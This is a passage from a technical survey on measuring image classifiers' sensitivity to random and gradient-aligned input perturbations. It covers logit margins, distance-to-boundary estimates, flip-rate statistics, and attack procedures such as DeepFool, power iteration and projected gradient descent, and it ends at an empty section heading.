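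The cross-entropy loss is just as flat while the network is confident and correct. Once the image is well past the decision boundary, the loss grows about as fast as the true class's logit falls behind the largest logit. An average loss over many images therefore comes mostly from those near or beyond the boundary, and barely reflects how much the margin has shrunk for the rest. The loss is still the natural output for studying training, and many attacks follow its gradient, although *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out that saturation can reduce that gradient to zero.

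The divergence between the original and perturbed output distributions also captures shifts in probability among the classes the model didn't predict, and it doesn't require a true label. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines sensitivity as this divergence averaged over perturbations. The measure suits applications that use the probabilities themselves, such as risk estimation, but it is a poor indicator of how close a confident classifier is to changing its prediction.

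A score based on the change in the largest probability can also be close to zero when the label flips. Kalita and Singh (2026) note this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* about their own score, which averages the change over six mild image operations. If the cat photograph's logits for "cat" and "dog" were swapped, the largest probability would stay the same. The score therefore has to follow the class that the network originally predicted. The margin has to follow that class too, because it can never become negative if it is recomputed for whichever class is currently ahead.

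### Single logits and the whole logit vector

A single logit is easy to differentiate, but it doesn't show how one class's score compares with the others. In the example, the predicted class's logit does not change at all. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that the decision depends on the differences between scores, not necessarily on the scores themselves.

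Dividing the change in a logit by its starting value removes the effect of scale but not that of an added constant. A rise from 5 to 6 is 20%, but with 100 added to every logit it is about 1%. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, uses such a relative change to compare final layers that score a class by an inner product with the image's features with ones that score it by distance. The inner-product layer almost always comes out as more sensitive, partly because its logits are often small. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the features lie on average at 90.01 degrees to the weights of the wrong classes, so the logits for those classes are close to zero and any change in them is relatively large. Wang also finds that the distance-based layer keeps much more accuracy under attack, which is evidence that does not depend on the ratio.

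The length of the change in the logit vector reflects changes in all classes, including any shift common to all of them. Training does not constrain such a common shift, because the softmax cancels it. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) finds that changing an image's brightness shifts the logits of a robust network, so the effect can occur with ordinary inputs. The length a common shift produces also grows with the number of classes. Raising every logit by 1 gives a length of about 3.2 with ten classes and 32 with a thousand.

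Subtracting the average change from each logit's change removes the common part. In the table, the length is then 4.1 with or without the added 3. Another option is the range, the largest change minus the smallest, which is 5 in both cases. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026), a study of data privacy, uses the range for this reason and so obtains a bound that does not grow with the number of candidates.

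The length of the logit change can still rule out a label change. Kalita and Singh prove that a label can change only if the margin is at most √2 times this length. The cat photograph has a margin of 1.8, so it keeps its label unless the length is at least 1.27. In the three-class example, √2 × 5 is about 7.1, which is less than the margin of 10, so the label cannot change. A longer change doesn't show that the label changed, because it may widen the margin or only rearrange the losing classes. Removing the common shift first lets the test rule out more label changes, and the test remains valid because the differences between logits stay the same.

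### Logit scale in real networks

Differences in output scale can be large enough in practice to distort a comparison between networks. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) trained predictive-coding networks of one design on CIFAR-10, some with cross-entropy and some with squared error. Accuracy was 78.5% with cross-entropy and 79.0% with squared error, but the average logit vector lengths were 11.52 and 0.78, and the average margins were 2.69 and 0.49. The lengths differ by a factor of 15 and the margins by a factor of 5.5, so multiplying by a single constant can't convert one set of outputs into the other. The comparison therefore depends on whether each network's response is divided by its typical logit length or its typical margin, and the margin is the better choice because it decides the label. The exact figures may not carry over to standard classifiers, because predictive-coding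 networks compute their internal activity by an iterative settling process.

*Caliber* (2026), which studies noise added to the scores that an online model returns, takes this second approach. It notes that a ResNet-50 may have margins ten times as large as a smaller network's on the same data, and measures the noise relative to each model's median margin. The same normalisation works for input perturbations. Dividing by each image's own margin instead is more informative, but the result becomes unstable for images that start very close to the boundary.

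Raw margins can also misrank models by robustness. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the gap between the two largest logits is smaller in robust networks than in ordinary ones, so choosing the network with the larger margin would favor the less robust one.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that the overall scale of the logits does not affect how the margin ranks images within a single network. It can, however, change a ranking by softmax scores. In Cacioli's experiment, dividing the logits of the cross-entropy networks by about 15 changed no predictions, but it made the difference between the top two probabilities worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions. The chance that a correct prediction scored higher than an incorrect one fell from 0.841 to 0.789.

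The temperature is the number that divides the logits before the softmax, and people often adjust it to make probabilities match observed accuracy. Two copies of a network with different temperatures have the same decision boundary, but their probabilities respond differently to the same perturbation. Changing the temperature can also make attacks fail without moving the boundary, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as an illusion of robustness. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports very large robustness for networks trained at high temperature, but one should rule out this illusion before accepting the result.

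Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, score a model by comparing where its gradient is concentrated in the image with where the image has structure, instead of using the gradient's raw magnitude. The ranking agreed with attack-based rankings on about 84% of model pairs, but the score doesn't give a distance or perturbation size at which a prediction would fail.

### Margin divided by gradient length

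Scale cancels if one divides the margin by the length of its own gradient, the calculation that placed the cat photograph's boundary 0.2 away. With many classes, one has to repeat it for every rival. Let k be the predicted class and j a rival, with logits z_k and z_j. The boundary between them lies where z_k − z_j reaches zero, and the image changes class at the first boundary it meets, so the estimate is the smallest distance over all rivals:

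distance to the boundary ≈ min over j ≠ k of (z_k − z_j) / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_j‖₂.

The numerator is in logits and the denominator is in logits per unit of input, so the ratio is in input units. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the difference between logits, even if the constant varies from image to image.

The minimum matters because the class with the second-highest logit need not have the nearest boundary. With logits (12, 2, 0), the predicted class leads the other two by 10 and 12. If the gradients of these differences have lengths 20 and 40, the boundaries lie 0.5 and 0.3 away, so the third-placed class has the nearer one. Checking every class requires the gradient of every logit, or ten gradients per image for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. Checking only the few highest-scoring alternatives takes less computation but can overestimate the distance to the nearest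 boundary.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the formula for linear classifiers, where it is exact. For other networks, its algorithm takes the step given by the formula, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. Etmann and colleagues use the single-step version, which they call linearized robustness, and prove that it is exact if the network is linear up to the nearest boundary. That condition usually fails in practice, but on 1,000 validation images each from MNIST and ImageNet, they found that the estimate correlated closely with the distances found by a strong iterative attack. They had trained these networks with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which may have made them more nearly linear, so the agreement could be weaker for networks trained without it.

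The formula can overestimate or underestimate the distance to the boundary. It greatly overestimates the distance if the gradient is nearly zero at the image but grows a short way off. Terms vary between publications. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "margin" only for the distance in input space and calls the difference between logits the "logit margin".

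The raw margin is sometimes enough to rank images within one model. The final layer of most networks is linear in its input features, so an image's distance to a boundary in feature space is the difference between two logits divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the margin ranks images exactly as that distance does. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) finds that, for the robust networks it examines, replacing the exact feature-space distance with the margin makes a negligible difference to the detection of vulnerable images. Using the margin saves time, but raw margins are still not comparable between models.

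Other fields of testing also use an image's distance to the decision boundary. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) studies how storing a network's weights at lower precision moves its decision boundaries. It treats a shift that is large relative to an image's estimated distance as a warning that the label may change.

### The same output for both probes

A sensitivity gap is meaningful only if both probes are scored on the output whose gradient supplied the direction. A common mistake is to follow the gradient of the loss and then record how far the logit vector moves. With true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

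∇L = Σ p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), summed over the rivals j,

where p_j is the probability of class j. It is an average of the directions toward each rival, weighted by probability. When one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, this is close to the direction that reduces the true class's lead over that rival. When several are level, it is a compromise between them. In neither case need it be the direction that moves the logit vector furthest.

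The random probe doesn't have this problem, because its typical response covers every direction equally. In the ten-class network described earlier, the gap is about 50. If the loss gradient happened to lie along the second most sensitive direction, the mismatch would lower the measured ratio to about 17, even though the network was the same.

For questions about decisions, the simplest consistent choice is to use the gradient of z_k − z_j, where k is the predicted class and j is one rival, to set the direction of the gradient-aligned probe, and to record that same difference under both the random and gradient-aligned probes. The overall margin is also worth recording, because a different rival may overtake the predicted class as the perturbation grows.

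### Label changes and the choice of label

Whether the label changes doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs or on a constant added to all of them, and it is usually what matters to a user. But it doesn't measure movement that stops short of the decision boundary. Kalita and Singh tested which scores separated correct predictions from errors among those made with at least 90% confidence. The share of mild perturbations that kept the label did no better than chance (0.508, where 0.5 is guessing), while the margin reached 0.773.

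Reporting a continuous score alongside the rate of label changes meets both needs. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) did this for three ImageNet networks in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*. They applied 1,000 patterns of random noise and 1,000 of Gabor noise, which consists of regular stripes, to 5,000 photographs at an ℓ∞ size of 12 brightness steps. Their continuous score for each pattern is the largest change in any one output, averaged over images. The outputs appear to be probabilities, since the results are percentages. The table gives the median over patterns.

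| Network | Output change, random noise | Labels changed, random noise | Output change, Gabor noise | Labels changed, Gabor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 11.8% | 13.2% | 31.8% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.3% | 25.8% | 37.7% | 46.8% |
| VGG-19 | 13.9% | 21.0% | 39.1% | 55.5% |

By both measures, ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise and less sensitive to Gabor noise, so the reversal does not depend on the choice of output. The continuous score also captures output changes that leave the label the same. For at least half of the photographs, random noise almost never changed ResNet-50's label, yet its outputs for the median photograph still moved by 13.3%.

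Co and colleagues count changes from the network's original prediction and ignore the true label. This is the right way to measure stability, and it works on unlabelled images. Measuring error requires the true label, and stability and accuracy can differ widely. Kalita and Singh tested seven networks on a set of retinal scans. The networks were only 57% to 66% accurate, but they kept their predictions under 91% to 94% of the mild perturbations. These stability figures are slightly too high because one of the six perturbations, a small rotation, left the images unaltered, but many of the predictions were still both stable and wrong.

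The margin and the distance estimate can also be computed with either the predicted or the true label. Before any perturbation, both are at least zero with the predicted label, but with the true label they are negative for a misclassified image. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses this sign to show which side of the boundary an image is on. Wang and colleagues use the true class for labelled images and the predicted class for the rest, so the two sets of scores measure different things wherever the network is wrong. A perturbation that corrects a wrong prediction lowers the error rate but raises the flip rate.

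## Drawing random perturbations and summarising the response

To run the random probe on one image, we draw d independent values from a standard normal distribution, divide the resulting vector by its ℓ2 length and multiply it by the perturbation size ε. We add the result to the image, run the network, record the new margin and whether the label changed, and repeat with fresh draws. Normal values make every direction equally likely because the vector's probability density depends only on its length. Values drawn uniformly from an interval would favor directions toward the corners of a cube.

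All the summaries below can be computed from one stored list of responses. When comparing two networks, it helps to use the same random perturbations for both, because chance then affects them in similar ways.

Noise can push pixel values outside the range 0 to 1. Clipping them back shortens the perturbation and changes its direction, so one should remeasure its length afterwards. Without clipping, the network receives images that no camera could produce. Either choice works if it is applied to both probes.

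### Spheres, balls, raw noise and random signs

Many studies skip the normalising step or draw from another distribution. The table gives the resulting ℓ2 length of the perturbation for a 3,072-dimensional input, and the setting that produces a length of 2.

| Distribution | ℓ2 length | Setting for a length of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface of a sphere of radius R | R | R = 2 |
| Inside of a ball of radius R | 0.9997R on average | R = 2.0 |
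| Gaussian noise, standard deviation σ per value | 55.4σ, varying by about 1.3% | σ = 0.036 |
| Random signs, each value +a or −a | 55.4a | a = 0.036 |
| Uniform noise between −a and a | about 32a | a = 0.0625 |

Sampling from a ball gives almost the same results as sampling from a sphere because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just inside its surface. Nearly all samples from a ball of radius R therefore have size close to R, so they provide almost no information about smaller perturbations.

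At equal ℓ2 length, all five distributions give essentially the same root-mean-square response in the linear range. Their flip rates also agree if many inputs contribute to the gradient, because the combined effect of independent noise on many inputs is close to normal, as Han and colleagues show using a central limit theorem. The flip rates differ if only one input contributes to the gradient. Random signs then change the margin by the same amount every time, while Gaussian noise occasionally changes it by several times as much.

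Comparing probes in different norms gives a misleading gap between their responses. Suppose the gradient-aligned probe changes every value of the cat photograph by 0.01, following the signs of the derivatives, while the random probe has an ℓ2 length of 0.01. Both have an ε of 0.01, but the sign perturbation is 55 times as long in ℓ2. If the derivatives follow a bell curve, the gradient-aligned response is about 2,450 times the random one. Using random signs of size 0.01 instead would give the correct ℓ∞ ratio of 44.

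The opposite mistake hides a real difference between the effects of random and gradient-aligned perturbations. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per value moves the cat's margin as much as a gradient-aligned probe with an ℓ2 length of 0.2, but only because the noise is 55 times as long.

Sutton and colleagues avoided this problem in a training experiment that compared noise drawn from cubes with noise drawn from balls. They paired cubes extending 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on either side of zero with balls of radius 3.2, 16 and 32, respectively, so the noise vectors in each pair had about the same average length.

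### How many draws each summary needs

In the linear range, one output's response to a random draw is approximately normal with mean zero. The root-mean-square response estimated from n draws has a relative standard error of 1/√(2n), or about 7% for 100 draws. A flip rate p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), so estimating small rates with the same relative precision takes many more draws.

| Summary | Draws per image | Standard error or bound |
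|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square change in one output | 100 | 7% of the value |
| Root-mean-square change in one output | 5,000 | 1% of the value |
| Flip rate near 50% | 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Flip rate near 1% | 10,000 | 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the value |
| Flip rate when no draw changes the label | 2,000 | Below 0.15%, with 95% confidence |
| Average flip rate over 10,000 images | 1 | At most 0.5 percentage points |

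If each draw flips the label with probability p, the chance of seeing no flips in n draws is (1−p)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, which gives the upper bound on the flip rate when no flips are seen. For 2,000 draws the bound is about 0.15%, so an image with no flips could still have a flip rate of one in a thousand.

A single draw per image can be enough to estimate an average over a dataset because the errors for individual images tend to cancel. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) reports that one draw was often accurate enough in practice. However, the average can hide large differences between images, because a few fragile images may contribute most of it.

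Measuring a flip rate of one in a million to within 10% would take about 100 million draws. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) uses multi-level splitting to reduce this number. The method sets a series of falling margin thresholds, estimates the chance of passing each one given that the draw passed the one before, and multiplies these chances to estimate the flip rate. At each threshold, new samples start from those that passed the previous one. If the search finds no misclassified input, the result is only a statistical estimate and does not prove that none exists.

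Anderson (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, computes an upper bound on the misclassification probability for any noise distribution and derives a number of samples that is enough for the bound to hold with overwhelming probability. On MNIST classifiers, the method certified uniform ℓ∞ noise with a radius nearly 50 times that of the best existing method. The certificate limits how often random noise causes an error, so an adversarial perturbation may still exist within that radius.

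Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, summarise the response as a mean squared error instead. Their measure suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on that error at a given perturbation size and needs only the network's inputs and outputs. This error includes mistakes the network already made without noise, so it does not measure sensitivity alone.

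### Why the largest of many draws is not the worst case

The largest change over many random draws is a poor estimate of the worst case. With 3,072 input dimensions, the best cosine with the gradient among 2,000 draws is typically about 0.06, so the most damaging draw has about 6% of the effect of a gradient-aligned probe of the same size. For the cat photograph at a size of 0.2, the most damaging draw lowers the margin by 0.11, compared with 1.8 for the gradient-aligned probe.

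The largest cosine among the draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A draw needs a cosine of 0.5 to have half the effect of the gradient-aligned probe, and the chance of that is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Because the maximum depends on the number of draws, maxima from studies that take different numbers are not comparable. A fixed percentile, such as the 99th, doesn't have this problem.

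### The flip rate of a linear boundary

The flip rate of a two-class network that is linear near the image has a simple formula. Let m be the margin and g its gradient, so that the boundary lies at a distance r = m/‖g‖₂. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per value changes the margin by g·δ, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖₂. The label flips when this change is below −m, so

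flip rate = Φ(−m / (σ‖g‖₂)) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. A probe of length ε corresponds to σ = ε/√d, which gives

flip rate ≈ Φ(−r√d/ε).

The cat photograph has 3,072 inputs and lies at a distance r = 0.2 from the boundary. The flip rate is about 1.4 in 100 million for a probe of length 2, which is ten times that distance. It rises to 0.3% at 20 times the distance, 3% at 30 times and 16% at 55 times. The flip rate never exceeds 50% when the boundary between two classes is flat, so a higher measured rate proves that the linear model has failed.

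Inverting the formula turns a measured flip rate into an estimate of the distance to the boundary. If 1% of draws of length ε change the label, a linear boundary would be 2.33ε/√d away.

### Estimating the flip rate from gradients

Han and colleagues define average-case robustness for Gaussian noise as one minus the flip rate. On convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sampled estimate took about 10,000 noisy copies per image to converge. With that many copies, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. Sampling this many copies for each of 50 images took 20 minutes with a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on a graphics processor handling one copy at a time.

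Han and colleagues replace most of this sampling with a version of the linear formula for many classes. For each rival, they divide the predicted class's lead by σ times the length of that lead's gradient. They then use a joint normal distribution with one dimension per rival, whose correlations are the cosines between the gradients, because one draw may cross several boundaries and adding up the separate flip rates would give too high a total. Evaluating this distribution still requires some sampling, but for ten classes the sampling is in nine dimensions instead of 3,072.

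Their Taylor estimator uses the leads and gradients at the image. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator averages them over noisy copies of the image, which gives the linear function that best fits the network across the noise. About five copies were enough. On the same 50 images, the Taylor estimator took 2 seconds and the MMSE estimator took 6. Their advantage over sampling is smaller when the processor handles many copies at once. The sampling time then fell to 35 seconds, compared with under 1 second for the Taylor estimator and 2 seconds for MMSE.

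Both estimators become less accurate as the noise grows, because the network is less linear over longer distances. They stayed accurate at larger σ on networks trained with a penalty on gradient length, which tend to be closer to linear. Averaging corrects for curvature that is equal in every direction, because noise of a given length then shifts the margin by nearly the same amount on every draw, and the averaged lead includes that shift. The error remains when the curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

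Han and colleagues also derive error bounds for boundaries described by quadratic functions. These bounds multiply the contributions of all rival classes, so they would approach zero if one boundary were almost flat, even if the others were strongly curved. This makes them unreliable as guarantees for more than two classes. The experiments used sampled flip rates as the reference, so they cannot reveal errors much smaller than half a percentage point.

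The softmax probability of the predicted class was a poor substitute for either estimator. Han and colleagues trained a small network to tell the most robust CIFAR-10 images from the least robust by appearance. The network was right 92% of the time when the images were ranked by the MMSE estimate and 58% when they were ranked by softmax probability, though the test set had only 50 images. The least robust images often showed an object close in colour to its background.

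### Sutton and colleagues' theorem

The theorem of Sutton and colleagues bounds the flip rate for a flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance r from the image and one samples uniformly from a ball of radius kr, with k of at least 1, then

flip rate ≤ ½ (1 − 1/k²)^(d/2).

In the proof, the part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball, centred on the nearest boundary point, with radius r√(k² − 1). The bound is the volume of that half-ball divided by the volume of the original ball. With 3,072 input dimensions, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ at k = 5 and 10⁻⁷ at k = 10.

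For any fixed k, the bound falls exponentially as the number of inputs grows. If k grows in proportion to √d, the bound approaches a constant, which agrees with the √d law.

Sutton and colleagues extend the result to randomly sampled data. They draw two classes from two slightly offset balls of equal radius and separate them with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In high dimensions, most points from each ball lie close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so their distance to the boundary is about half the offset. The classifier is accurate, and a small directed change flips the predicted class of most points, but random changes rarely flip any. A more general theorem allows a boundary that is not flat, provided its slope is limited.

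The result depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. When the classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, typical points lie at a distance of order 1/√d from the boundary. The component of random noise toward the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the flip rate no longer goes to zero as d grows.

### The test with 2,000 draws

Sutton and colleagues trained a separate two-class network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and for six classes of German traffic signs. Each network was a reduced version of the VGG design with a single output, trained for 100 epochs with a squared-error loss. They also tested existing ResNet-50 and VGG-19 networks on 20,480 ImageNet images.

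The attack computed the loss gradient once, at the original image, and moved the image along it. The researchers tried 256 equally spaced lengths from 0 to 5 and kept the shortest one that changed the label. For each image whose label the attack changed, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball and scaled them to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the attack's length, without clipping the pixels. An image counted as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed its label. They reused the same 2,000 directions for every image, so the results for different images are not fully independent.

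The table gives results on test images. For the three smaller datasets, each figure is the median over selected class pairs. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 2,000 draws changes the label under the linear model, using the attack's length as the distance to the boundary.

| Data | Inputs | Flipped by the attack | Random, 2 times | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times | Linear prediction, 10 times |
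|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% | 0.003% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,352 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% | 0.1% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | near 0 | near 0 | 2.5% | near 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97% | near 0 | near 0 | 1.4% | near 0 |

Random perturbations of the same length as the attack flipped almost no images. Perturbations ten times as long flipped a median of 41% of the attackable CIFAR-10 images across nine of the 45 class pairs, thousands of times the share expected with a linear boundary. Across all 45 pairs, the median was about 29%, and individual pairs ranged from 5% to 59%.

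The Fashion-MNIST row is weaker evidence against a linear boundary because the prediction of 0.1% assumes independent noise in each colour channel. Sutton and colleagues copied each image's 784 brightness values into three channels. If the noise was also drawn once and copied to all three, the prediction could rise to about 99%.

These are percentages of images, and the share of draws that change the label can be much lower. In two published examples at ten times the attack's length, 83 of the 2,000 draws (4.15%) changed the label of a cat picture and 4 (0.2%) changed the label of an aeroplane picture.

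#### Was the attack longer than necessary?

The attack's length is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because the gradient can change direction along the way. If the true distance is shorter, a perturbation ten times as long as the attack is more than ten times that distance. The flip rate rises so steeply in this range that a small correction is enough to explain the observed 41%. A linear boundary would produce that rate if every attack were 1.6 times as long as necessary.

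Inverting the linear formula for the two example images gives larger corrections. The attack on the cat had a length of 1.94, but the cat's flip rate under random noise implies a linear boundary 0.61 away. For the aeroplane, the attack length was 0.39 and the implied distance is 0.20. Both images are atypical because random noise flipped them. The linear explanation would fail for the cat if an iterative attack could not flip it with a perturbation much shorter than 1.94.

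The spacing of the tested lengths probably explains some of the rare flips by random perturbations of the same length as the attack. Neighbouring lengths are about 0.02 apart, so an image 0.001 from the boundary gets an attack about 20 times longer than necessary. In one pair of traffic-sign classes, attacks averaged only 0.24 in length, and random perturbations no longer than the attack flipped 1.8% of the attackable test images. Typical CIFAR-10 attacks are 0.4 to 1.5 long, so the spacing has little effect on the result for random perturbations ten times as long as the attack.

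#### Is the boundary curved?

Curvature could also produce the 41%. If the margin curves downward on average, random noise lowers it on nearly every draw, by an amount that grows with the square of the noise length. A random probe could then flip the label without much help from its component along the gradient. Even if every attack were the shortest possible, the result could be explained by noise ten times as long as the attack lowering the margin by about 37% on average.

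The differences between CIFAR-10 class pairs fit both explanations. With a linear boundary and a minimal attack, the flip rate depends only on the noise length as a multiple of the attack length, so it should be the same for every pair. In the training results, however, the median share of images flipped by noise ten times as long as the attack is 9% for the 13 pairs whose attacks averaged less than 0.75 in length, and 31% for the 22 pairs whose attacks averaged 1 or more. The gradient can turn more over a longer attack, and the noise is also longer, which increases the effect of curvature.

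Two further measurements would distinguish the explanations. An iterative attack would give a better estimate of the shortest distance. Applying each random perturbation with both signs would reveal curvature, because the two changes in the margin cancel if the network is linear. Half their sum is the part due to curvature, up to small higher-order terms. Sutton and colleagues report only label changes, so their data cannot distinguish the explanations. An attack somewhat longer than necessary probably explains at least part of the result, since a factor of 1.6 is modest for a search along one fixed line.

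On ImageNet, the required corrections are much larger. A linear boundary would give an even chance of a flip in 2,000 draws only if the attack were about 11 times as long as necessary. Few images flipped, which agrees with the theorem that noise becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows.

### DeepFool and random perturbations of equal size

In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) compared how far random and gradient-aligned perturbations move a network's outputs. They used DeepFool, the iterative attack described earlier, on 16,500 ImageNet images and two networks, VGG-19 and the older AlexNet. For each image, they also drew a random perturbation of the same length as the DeepFool one.

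Their measure is the relative change in the full logit vector divided by the relative change in the image. For DeepFool, it averaged 102 on AlexNet and 117 on VGG-19. For random perturbations, it averaged below 2 on AlexNet and about 3 on VGG-19, so the DeepFool average was more than 50 times as large on AlexNet and about 39 times as large on VGG-19.

Both ratios fall within the range of about 12 to 390 that the first-order theory allows for a full vector of 1,000 logits. They probably understate the sensitivity gap, because DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary rather than the direction that moves the logit vector furthest.

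Maheshwari and colleagues convert the measure into the number of bits needed to store each input value. The largest values under DeepFool, 651 and 825, require 11 bits. By the same rule, the random averages require only 2 or 3 bits. This is close to the finding of Franceschi and colleagues that most images kept their label at 3 bits.

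## Finding the gradient-aligned direction and checking it

A gradient-aligned probe depends on a computed direction, whereas a random probe needs only random numbers. If the direction is computed incorrectly, the network looks less sensitive than it is. There are three common ways to find the direction. The table shows how much computation each takes, at typical settings, for one image and a curve with 20 perturbation sizes.

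| Procedure | Work per image | What the curve shows |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient, followed along a ray | 1 gradient, 20 runs of the network | One output along a fixed straight line |
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | 20 products with the Jacobian, 40 runs of the network | Movement of all the logits along the line that is steepest at the start |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps and 3 restarts at each size | 1,200 gradients | The largest response that the search found at each size |

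### One gradient along a fixed ray

For the cat photograph, we compute the gradient of the margin once, reverse it so that the margin falls, and scale it to each perturbation size. If the margin is 1.8 and the gradient has length 9, the linear prediction is a margin of 0.9 at size 0.1 and zero at size 0.2. If the measured margins are instead 0.95 and 0.5, the gradient has changed direction or shrunk along the way.

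The curve is a cross-section of the network's output along a straight line from the image. Its initial slope is the length of the gradient, and a later bend reflects how the network behaves along that line. The worst case at size ε includes all smaller perturbations, so a curve used as a lower bound on the worst-case drop in margin should carry forward the lowest margin found so far.

### Power iteration for the whole logit vector

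A single gradient cannot give the direction that moves the whole logit vector fastest. The length of the logit change is zero at the image and has a corner there, so it has no gradient to follow. Power iteration finds the direction by passing a perturbation back and forth through the Jacobian J. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give the steps:

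1. Start with a random unit vector v in the input space.
2. Compute Jv, the change that v causes in the logits, and scale it to unit length to get u.
3. Compute Jᵀu, the gradient of the logits weighted by u, and scale it to unit length to get a new v.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the length of Jv stops growing. That length is the largest singular value, s₁.

Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value. The earlier ten-class network has singular values of 9, 3 and eight 1s. If v starts with equal components along all ten directions, one round multiplies them by 81, 9 and 1, which gives v a cosine of 0.993 with the steepest direction. A second round raises the cosine to 0.9999. Convergence is slower if the two largest singular values are close, but then both directions are almost equally steep and the estimate of s₁ is still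 good.

The procedure requires only products of the Jacobian with vectors, not the full matrix. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses such products to avoid storing the Jacobian. This saves little with ten classes, because ten backward passes through the network give all ten rows, but it saves a lot with 1,000.

To first order, v and −v move the logits equally far, but their effects can differ for larger perturbations, so both are worth testing. The resulting curve is useful for studying changes in the whole output, but not for studying label changes.

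Roth and colleagues view an ordinary loss gradient as one backward pass of this procedure, with u set by the loss. That pass multiplies each component by its singular value only once. In the ten-class example, a u with equal components would give a gradient whose cosine with the steepest direction is 0.91, and a u close to one of the weaker directions would give a much lower cosine. On CIFAR-10, they found that perturbations from a ten-step attack aligned strongly with the steepest singular directions, measured at the layer before the logits. They argue that this is why a penalty on gradient length does not protect a network well enough against repeated search.

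### Searching again at each size

The ray and power iteration both choose a direction at the image and keep it. Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient as the image moves. To lower the margin F under the ℓ∞ norm, each step is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − α sign(∇F(x_t)) ),

where α is the step size. The projection Π limits the total change in each input value to ±ε and keeps the value between 0 and 1. Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation to ε if it has become longer.

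Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked networks for Fashion-MNIST with 20 steps of 0.25ε each, a total of 5ε and enough to cross the allowed range of 2ε more than twice. Each search began at a random point within the limit, because the gradient at the image may be unrepresentative. To measure accuracy, Durgule ran three searches per image and kept the worst result. The loss stopped rising before the twentieth step. Other networks may need far more steps, and the usual test is to increase the number until the result stops changing. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), accuracy under attack had levelled off between 500 and 1,000 steps.

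Each point on this curve comes from its own search, so neighbouring points may lie in quite different directions, and a bend in the curve does not measure curvature along any line. The true worst case cannot become milder as ε grows, so if the measured damage falls, the search at the larger ε has failed. Starting one of the searches at each ε from the result at the previous ε prevents this.

Only the repeated search can use slopes that are steeper away from the image. Roth and colleagues measured the largest singular value at increasing distances from CIFAR-10 images, along both random and adversarial directions. In an ordinarily trained network, it became large a short distance from the image, so a direction fixed at the start misses some of the steepest slopes. In networks trained on perturbed images, it stayed low over the range of perturbation sizes used in training and the network stayed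 close to linear, so a fixed direction should come closer to the worst case.

The repeated search gains nothing at very small perturbation sizes. Roth and colleagues prove that if the network is linear throughout the allowed region, a search for the largest logit change becomes power iteration as its step size goes to infinity. When both input and output are measured in ℓ2, power iteration converges to the largest singular value. But even for a linear network, finding the ℓ∞-bounded perturbation that moves the logits furthest in ℓ2 is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. A search can therefore stop at a perturbation that is only locally optimal.

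### How close the direction has to be

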